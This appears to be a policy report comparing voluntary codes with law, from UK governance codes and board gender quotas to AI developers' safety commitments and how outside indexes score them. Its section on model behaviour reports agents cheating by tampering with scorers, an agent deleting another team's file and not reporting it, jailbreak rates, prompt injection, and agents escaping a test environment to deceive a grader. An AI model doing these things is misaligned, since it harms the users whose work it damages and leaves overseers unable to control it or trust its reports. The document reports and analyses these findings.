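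Both studies found that dismissals came faster, but they reached different conclusions about the cause. The difference in dates may matter, because most adopters complied after 1992 and many of the forced departures that Dahya and colleagues counted came in the second or third year after complying. A study that stops in 1995 would miss many of them. Even so, the evidence that the code changed who sat on boards is much stronger than the evidence that it changed what boards did. Dahya and colleagues add that replacing more executives does not necessarily improve a company's results, and that earlier research had found little connection between outside directors and profits.

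### What companies wrote when they departed

A voluntary code is supposed to work better than a law because a company with unusual needs can depart from a provision and explain why to investors. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked whether companies did so. They read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004 and recorded each company's position on eight provisions of the code then in force.

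Average compliance per provision rose from 76.7 to 91.4 per cent. The share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from more than 90 per cent at the start to 44 per cent by 2004.

Compliance rose most on two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the Cadbury code. Compliance with the one-year limit on directors' notice periods rose from 35 to 80 per cent. The share of companies that had named a senior independent director, to whom investors could take concerns about the chair, rose from 57 to 92 per cent. Compliance on audit committees, where the code had changed little, stayed about the same. This is some evidence that the code itself had an effect, since a general trend towards better governance would not obviously have favoured the newest provisions. But companies also had the most room to improve on those provisions, and big investors were campaigning against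 long notice periods at the time.

The explanations were much less impressive. Arcot and colleagues sorted them by whether the company gave no reason, a general reason, or a specific reason that an outsider could check. Their standard was lenient, because they did not assess whether the specific reasons were good.

Two companies that had not named a senior independent director show the difference. BBA wrote in 1998 that "three new non-executive directors have been appointed within the last 12 months" and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one. An investor could check this reason and ask about it again a year later. Reuters, the news company, wrote in 1999 that "it considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present", which merely restated its decision.

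Companies gave no explanation for 17 per cent of departures, although the arrangement requires one. For most provisions, they gave a specific reason for only about one departure in five.

Individual companies' explanations did not improve with time either. Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they started complying. Specific explanations became more common after 2001, but largely because companies with poor explanations were quicker to start complying. Among companies that stopped complying, Arcot and colleagues found only one that gave a lasting, checkable reason. We would expect more such companies if firms were adjusting their governance to their circumstances, as the theory of comply-or-explain assumes.

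Shareholders seem to have paid little attention. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no outside directors. In its reports, the company said its directors were "mindful" of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. According to Arcot and colleagues, shareholders apparently did not object while business was good. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Under pressure from shareholders, who had by then lost money, it appointed its first outside director in March 2005 and four more by September.

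Investors might have earned more by reading the explanations. A portfolio of companies that complied or gave specific reasons for not complying returned about 5 per cent a year more than a portfolio of those that gave general reasons or none. Adjusting for company size and book-to-market ratio widened the gap to more than 12 per cent. Arcot and colleagues infer that a poor explanation is a sign of a poorly run company and that investors had not noticed this. However, a gap that large over so few years is suspicious, and they had not adjusted for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The sample also included only companies in the main share index at the end of 2003, so it left out those that had failed or shrunk by then.

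Arcot and colleagues propose deciding which provisions should stay voluntary by dividing the number of specific explanations for each provision by the number of missing ones. They reason that flexibility is useful only when companies have good reasons to depart from a provision, and is otherwise harmful. The ratio was highest for the senior independent director and the audit committee. It was below one for the minimum share of outside directors, the independence of those directors and the composition of the pay committee. At least 95 per cent of companies already met the first two of these three provisions, so making them compulsory would have required few companies to change.

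### Departures since 2022

The FRC now reads the annual reports of 100 companies each year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that the number disclosing at least one departure from the code fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Part of the fall probably comes from the provision on aligning executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Many companies used to explain departures from that provision, but only three did in 2025.

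In November 2026 the number rose back to 39, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and the annual board performance review. With samples of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 14-point rise runs from about 1 point to 27, so the increase could be small. This was also the first review under a revised code that took effect in 2025.

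A rise in departures could be a good or bad sign. The FRC welcomed this one as evidence that companies were using the code's flexibility, and said that the quality of explanations matters more than the number of departures. It found that some companies set out their reasons, the risks and what they had done about them, but that explanations overall were inconsistent and still needed to improve. These findings resemble those of Arcot and colleagues two decades earlier.

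Companies can also report fewer departures than they made. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), guidance issued in March, reports that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from at least one provision. The guidance doesn't give their number or motives. Compliance rates taken from companies' own statements are therefore probably somewhat too high, including those behind the fall between 2022 and 2025.

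When it published the guidance, the FRC (2026) also said that companies, investors and advisers have come to regard any departure from the code with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even where a different arrangement would serve their shareholders better. These declarations may be true, but the company has adopted an arrangement that does not suit it, and readers learn little from its report about how it is really governed.

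Under the guidance, a good explanation should be clear and persuasive. It should describe the background, give a convincing reason for the alternative the company chose, consider the risks and how the company is reducing them, and state whether and when the company intends to comply. The FRC's examples of weak explanations resemble those in the reports from 1999. In one example, a company kept a chair who was not independent because its outside directors had "determined" that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

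The 2026 review also found that companies often described what their boards had reviewed or discussed without saying what changed as a result. AI developers' safety reports have the same weakness.

Companies have responded quickly to Provision 29, a new provision on risk that makes boards more accountable for internal controls in financial years starting in 2026 or later. In the 2025 review, more than half of the 100 companies mentioned it, and a year later 92 reported that they were preparing for it. The government had planned to require a formal statement on controls by law but abandoned the bill, and Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) notes that Provision 29 has effectively replaced that plan. However, companies can easily say they are preparing, and the first full reports under the provision are not due until 2027.

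### The case for abolishing the code

Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, accept that the early code probably made managers more accountable, but argue that it has since served its purpose and should be abolished. The listing rules would still require companies to describe their governance, but companies would no longer measure themselves against a list of best practices.

They argue, in part, that companies would keep most of the code's arrangements without it. They point to AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, whose companies did not have to take the code into account. In the mid-2000s, shortly after the code began recommending that half of a board be independent, independent directors already made up 45 per cent of the average AIM board. By the end of that decade, most AIM companies also had different people as chair and chief executive.

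AIM is a useful but imperfect comparison group. By then the code had shaped investors' expectations for more than ten years, and AIM companies raised money from some of the same investors. If AIM companies were copying the code, the small gap between the two markets understates the code's effect. Their behaviour suggests that companies could keep following the norm, at least for a while, if the code were abolished.

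Cheffins and Reddy also argue that the code has become too long and too costly. It grew from 19 provisions in 1992 to 41 in 2018, plus 18 broader principles, many of which repeat company law or state the obvious. The number of companies on the London Stock Exchange fell from just under 2,000 in the early 1990s to 1,124 in 2021, and from 1999 new companies increasingly chose AIM over the main market. The code may explain some of this, but AIM had lighter rules in other respects too, and Cheffins and Reddy call excessive governance "at best" one of several causes. From 2010 to the time they wrote, companies could also avoid the code by joining a lower tier of the main market. Few did, partly because that tier had less prestige and its companies could not enter the best-known share indices.

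These two arguments are in tension, because if companies would follow the main provisions anyway, they cost little to follow. The cost must then come from the reporting and from provisions that companies follow only because investors dislike departures.

Another objection is that shareholders have little reason to enforce some parts of the code. Recent versions include provisions on employees and other groups affected by a company. If a company neglects these provisions, shareholders may even profit, and the people harmed have no vote.

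The FRC seems not to have answered Cheffins and Reddy directly, but its recent statements in effect defend the code. It agrees with them that box-ticking is a problem, but blames much of it on how people read the code. Its proposed remedy is to persuade investors that a well-reasoned departure is "not a red flag", and it encourages them to allow for such departures in their voting policies. It has also said that clear explanations are "just as valid as compliance" (FRC, 2025).

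The history supports this defence less than the FRC suggests. Its March guidance says that the code was never introduced as a compliance exercise. But Cheffins and Reddy point out that the Cadbury report urged large investors to make sure that companies complied. The report discussed departures only for smaller companies, and it still encouraged them to aim for full compliance. Investors who treat a departure as a fault are doing roughly what the committee asked. The FRC is now trying to change that habit with more guidance, addressed to people who have even less obligation to follow it than companies do.

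### Voluntary targets and legal quotas for women on boards

Policies on the number of women on boards allow a more direct comparison between guidance and law, because some countries set voluntary targets and others passed quotas with much the same aim.

In 2003 Norway's parliament approved a 40 per cent quota for women on the boards of public limited companies, but the government delayed it to see whether companies would meet it voluntarily by July 2005. Too few did, so the quota became compulsory in 2006, and companies that had not met it by the start of 2008 faced dissolution. *The Changing of the Boards* (Ahern and Dittmar, 2012) puts women's share of seats at 9 per cent in 2003. By 2008 it was about 40 per cent.

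The UK relied on voluntary targets for women on company boards. Women's share of board seats at the 350 largest listed companies rose from 9.5 per cent in 2011 to just over 40 per cent in 2022, according to the government-backed FTSE Women Leaders Review.

| | Start | End | Years | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, quota | 9% (2003) | about 40% (2008) | 5 | about 6 points |
| UK, voluntary targets | 9.5% (2011) | about 40% (2022) | 11 | about 3 points |

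The voluntary route took about twice as long to reach the same average. British companies still faced some legal pressure, because the 2011 review that set the first British target advised the government to keep the option of stronger measures, and the European Commission proposed an EU-wide quota in 2012. They could also learn from countries that had acted earlier.

Norway's experience shows that a threat of legislation does not always work. Most companies complied when the Cadbury committee made a similar threat in 1992, perhaps because its code was easier to satisfy. A British company could usually comply by adding two or three outsiders of its own choosing, while a typical Norwegian company had to replace or add a large part of its board within two years.

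Figures from the European Institute for Gender Equality show a similar ordering across the EU. In recent years women have held close to 40 per cent of board seats at the largest listed companies in countries with binding quotas, about a third in countries with softer measures, and less than a fifth in countries with neither. Quotas may not account for the whole difference, because countries that pass them may already be more favourable to women in business.

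Averages also hide the companies that lag behind. Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) reports that women held 44 per cent of board seats at the 350 largest UK companies in 2026, yet a third of the FTSE 250, the smaller companies in that group, were still below the voluntary 40 per cent target. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, made 18 recommendations to vote against company proposals for this reason, although roughly 80 companies had missed the target. Companies have much less room to lag behind under a quota with a penalty.

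Norway's quota law applied only to public limited companies. Bøhren and Staubo (2014), in *Does mandatory gender balance work?*, found that half of the companies exposed to it avoided it by changing to a legal form it did not cover. The 40 per cent average therefore describes only the companies that stayed, and overstates the quota's effect across all the companies it was meant to reach.

Economists still disagree about whether the Norwegian quota lowered companies' value. Ahern and Dittmar found that share prices fell when the government announced it and that the new boards were younger and less experienced. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022) re-examined the law and found no reliable effect on value.

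## AI developers' promises, scored against public records

No listing rule requires AI companies to report each year on their voluntary promises. Outside researchers have instead scored companies by looking for public evidence that they kept each promise. These scores measure only the conformity that companies choose to make public.

### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

The White House commitments fill three pages and include no test of whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 short passages, quoted word for word, and checked whether each of the 16 signers had done what each passage describes. A company got 1 point if its own public documents showed that it had and 0 if they did not, which made 480 scores in all. The researchers used evidence up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, partly for fairness, since every company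 could then raise its score by publishing more.

Under one passage, a company should report what it found when it red-teamed a model to decide whether the model was fit for release. Amazon had written that staff and outsiders red-teamed its Nova models, both by hand and automatically, but it had not published the findings, so it scored 0. Anthropic had published results for Claude 3.5 and scored 1. Amazon would presumably also have scored 1 if it had published a page of results, whatever they showed.

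Other passages were too vague to score with much confidence. For example, the companies promised to protect children without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step towards a promise even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta therefore got the point for child protection by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse there.

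Two of the researchers scored every question separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but slightly more than half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. The scorers got about halfway from that level to perfect agreement. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one question, so small gaps between companies like this one mean little.

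### Where companies scored well and badly

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent.

| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing of generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
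| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking figure includes full marks for the eight companies whose models produce no images or sound. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls from 53 to 50 per cent.

The first promise was red-teaming, but only seven companies earned the point for doing it internally. Adobe tests its image generator, Firefly, but scored 0 because its documents did not make clear which risks the tests covered. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments, from biological weapons to models copying themselves.

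Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this promise because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17 per cent. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent.

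These low scores are weak evidence that the companies guard their weights badly. Anthropic lost a point because its published policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that it restricted access to weights, though it may well have done so. Companies never promised to publish this information, and a full description of a security system could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points, so others could probably disclose as much without harm.

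In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and on reports from outsiders. Meta has said that it kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited this as public reporting instead, because they counted only sharing that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists its promises next to what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to others, though they do not accept every entry as proof.

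### Early and late signers

The first signers scored much higher than the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association that the largest developers set up in 2023, also scored well above non-members.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
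| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other signers | 10 | 40.7% |

These are nearly the same comparison, because all six Forum members signed in July 2023. The only other company in that round, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early. Extra time probably doesn't explain the gap either, since both 2023 groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, though Apple had only about five.

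Neither comparison shows what the commitments achieved, because every company in the study had signed and the researchers scored each one only once. A follow-up could apply the same 30 questions to developers that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI, or to documents from before July 2023. But companies wrote less about safety before then, partly because fewer people were asking, so a rise in scores could reflect better record-keeping as much as better conduct.

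### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The central promise made in Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. At least nine of the 16 companies met it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published only a draft.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so they had to do little new to keep the promise. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, which are based in three countries, all published theirs in February 2025. They are unlikely to have finished in the same month unless the deadline mattered to them. This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what AI companies did, but it shows only that they published documents, not that any of the five began testing its models differently.

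The latest check on the frameworks is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies, seven of which signed in Seoul, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks and since updated them. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu, still had none 16 months after the deadline. The reviewers told Mistral to publish a full framework. Counting the five other companies that had met the deadline, at least ten of the 16 signers had published a framework by mid-2026.

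The Seoul commitments can't be credited with all of the later progress. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. By January 2026, California required large developers to have a framework.

### How reviewers grade the frameworks

Seven experts on AI research and governance graded each company from A+ to F for the Future of Life Institute, using 37 indicators in six areas. They judged each company against an absolute standard, chose how much weight to give each indicator, and explained their grades in writing. The institute published the averages but kept individual grades confidential. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who is responsible.

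| Company | Signed in Seoul | Safety framework, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | not covered | F |

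The reviewers mainly criticize the frameworks for leaving companies too free to decide what happens when a model becomes dangerous. Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without top executives' agreement. xAI's framework sets thresholds, but no procedure links crossing one to a decision about releasing the model. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework without having any rule that would delay a product.

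Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, which makes them a very small comparison group. Their framework grades are D− and F, while the signers' grades range from B− to F. Much of that gap may come from differences between countries. Signing seems to have made little difference for Z.ai, the only signer among the three Chinese companies. Like Alibaba, it got a D− and has not published a framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices.

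Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower overall grade in July than in December, three kept the same grade, and only Meta improved, helped by a more detailed framework. Some of the decline may come from two indicators the institute added between the editions, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers also marked companies down for retreating from earlier promises. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

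The index has a weakness as a test of whether voluntary promises work. Half of its ten indicators on information sharing concern whether a company signed, endorsed or answered something. One of these five is whether the company signed the Seoul commitments, so signing can raise its grade even if nothing else changes. Another is whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire, and a third is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy as well as for unsafe conduct.

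The questionnaire lets companies correct the record by asking about matters that public documents often leave out, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing before a release. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered in 2026 and were also the five highest-ranked companies. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to reward, and the grades don't show how much each effect matters.

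### Whether developers have become less transparent

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on, only on what they disclose. Its 100 questions range from how a developer built a model to how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the best of ten companies scored 54 in the first edition, in 2023. A year later, the average was 58, above the previous best score.

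*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score then fell to 40. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training.

Transparency fell in 2025, though probably by less than 18 points. The Stanford team changed the questions for the first time, adding some on how developers acquire data and monitor the use of their models. It also scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may have pulled the average down. However, adding companies does not explain the drop in Meta's own score from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the new criteria and still concludes that individual companies had become significantly less open.

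The fall does not necessarily mean that companies broke their promises. The White House signers promised to report what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests, but not to disclose their training data or computing power. The two indexes also don't always move together, since a company can write more about its safety policy while revealing less about its models. Meta's transparency score halved between 2024 and 2025, but its safety grade rose in 2026, partly because it had published a fuller framework.

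Stanford HAI attributes differences in transparency mainly to how much each company cares about it, rather than to industry-wide incentives. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. That may be because business buyers demand this information before they sign a contract, though the companies differ in other ways too.

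The White House study and the transparency index both score documents, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. If that method misses something important about conduct, both sets of results will have the same gap. Testing the models themselves is a better check.

### Whether the scores match how models behave

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, cheats to complete ordinary work. Each model attempts 25 scenarios several times, and the tracker reports the average share of runs in which it cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free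 up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table sets some of the results beside the July safety grades.

| Developer | Overall safety grade | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% each; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
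| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Each developer's best result in the table gives some support to the grades, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do far better than xAI, which has the lowest grade of the four. But a company's grade is a poor guide to any particular model. The gap between Google's best and worst results is 55 points, larger than the 50 points between OpenAI's best model and Grok. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Neon and Hydrogen all come from Google and fall under the same safety framework. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than Neon, which may explain some of the gap, but age cannot explain much of the difference between Neon and Hydrogen, because Gray Swan dates its reports on them only six days apart.

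The differences among the best models are less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, at or near the 95 per cent level, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be close to that of either OpenAI's or Google's best model. Cheating is also hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

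None of the White House promises covers this kind of cheating, so a high rate does not show that a company broke one. Gray Swan's tests, in which people or programs try to trick a model into helping with a chemical or biological weapon, are closer to what the companies promised. Single attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra worked 1.4 per cent of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. OpenAI had also scored higher than Google on red-teaming in the White House study. With two companies, and almost two years between the measurements, the matching order could easily be a coincidence.

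The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An average across such tests would depend heavily on which ones it included.

A developer cannot improve its Gray Swan results just by writing more, as it can with the document scores. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Like the other scores, its results have no baseline for what developers would have done without their promises, since customers would not want agents that delete their files in either case.

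Good scores have not ruled out serious failures. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study, and the July safety index ranked it first for risk assessment. That month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that AI agents had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity exam. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the program that graded the exam.

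## Case histories of AI developers when a promise became costly

Some of the White House promises were easy to keep. In one, the signers agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws in their systems. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for such reports but excluded jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies, said the wording was so vague that a programme with these gaps "arguably complies".

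A developer that keeps a promise like this might not keep one that delays a profitable product. Suppose that half of all developers are committed and keep every promise. The other half are opportunists, who keep all their cheap promises but only 20 per cent of their costly ones. A developer that keeps a cheap promise is as likely to be an opportunist as it was before. If it keeps a costly one, the probability that it is committed rises from 50 per cent to:

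0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 per cent

The numbers are invented, but the decision rule drawn from Parrillo's interviews has the same implication, because a firm that follows guidance when doing so costs it nothing may place no value on goodwill or on avoiding penalties.

These cases are still imperfect evidence. A missing safety report makes the news, but a developer that delays a launch to finish a test may leave no public trace. Companies also publicise their own sacrifices. And a developer can avoid having to make a sacrifice by reinterpreting its promise or rewriting it beforehand.

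OpenAI had promised to red-team new models before release. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Transformer, staff rushed through the tests in one week before the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. It kept the promise as written, since the text set no minimum standard for the tests.

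### Models released before their safety reports

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use. The company said its new model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety testing.

Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant new models. In Seoul it had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment. The dates below come mainly from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development.

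| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model, which it calls experimental |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no safety report because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model internally, but does not answer questions about the UK's AI Security Institute |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version and a short safety report, which does not mention outside testers |
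| 28 April | Google adds that outside testers took part, without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes an open letter of protest from 60 UK parliamentarians |

The letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It also confirmed that it had given the institute access only after the March release.

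PauseAI's claim that Google broke the Seoul commitments is stronger for the promise to explain whether governments took part than for the promise to assess risks. Google says it tested the model before release, and the promise to assess risks did not say when a company must publish the results, so PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of that promise. Google would not answer when a reporter asked whether governments took part, though it could argue that this promise had no deadline either. The parliamentarians tried to close these gaps by asking Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish future reports on a fixed schedule.

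To keep its promises, Google would have had to delay the release by at most 22 days, the time between the release and the first report. The delay would probably have been shorter, because Google had already done its internal tests and mainly needed to write them up. Competition may explain why Google released the model before the report was ready, but not why it stayed silent about outside testers when one sentence would have been enough. A company that neglects a promise it could have kept fairly easily gives people less reason to trust it with harder ones.

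Publicity may have hastened the first report, which appeared a week after Fortune (2025) called its absence an apparent violation of Google's promises. But Google published the report on the same day as the preview version, which fits its explanation that it had considered the earlier release experimental.

Other developers also released models with little or no safety information. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". This position was defensible, since the White House text covered only the most powerful models and other OpenAI models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Nolan notes that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report about six weeks later.

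Google published a safety report when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The protest may have helped, but the EU's duties for new general-purpose models had begun to apply in August, so we cannot credit the improvement to the voluntary promises alone.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, is dated 15 April and replaced a version from December 2023.

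| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Allowed only if the risk that remains after safeguards is "medium" or lower | A model with "high" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a model further | Allowed only if the risk that remains after safeguards is "high" or lower | A model with "critical" capability needs safeguards during development too |
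| Persuasion and disinformation | A tracked risk with required tests | No longer a tracked risk |
| A rival releases a risky model | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

The last provision applies if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions for using it. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

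Critics of OpenAI's clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025). The racing model by Han and colleagues illustrates their worry. Developers in the model stay safe only if someone punishes those who cheat, but under the clause a careless rival could lead OpenAI to relax its own safeguards instead.

The conditions limit this danger, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition on overall risk could also be easier to meet than it seems. Once a rival has released a model that can help people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the overall risk, and each later developer could make the same argument.

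OpenAI did not say that any rival's release had prompted the change, so the clause was meant for a future situation when its promise would be harder to keep. Because OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, outsiders should at least be able to tell if it uses the clause.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, went further than most voluntary promises. It set AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping that promise.

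Anthropic met one demanding requirement in May 2025, when it first applied its third level of safeguards, designed partly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make biological weapons. In a post on the policy's later revision, Anthropic (2026) says that the need to comply led it to develop better classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. This is direct evidence that the requirement changed what Anthropic did, though it comes from the company itself. Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so this case does not show whether it would make a large sacrifice.

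On 14 May, eight days before it announced the new safeguards, Anthropic revised the policy so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the threats the standard addressed did not warrant such protection, because someone trying to make a weapon was more likely to trick a model than to steal it. This may well be right, but a company that could not meet its own standard in time would also have had a reason to revise it.

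Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, withdrew the general promise to pause. Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it would adopt regardless of what other companies did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

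| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or release | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Dramatic acceleration of progress | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
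| Threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons | Substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources | Significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model could replace scarce experts in making weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |
| Staff who see the full risk report | No such report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
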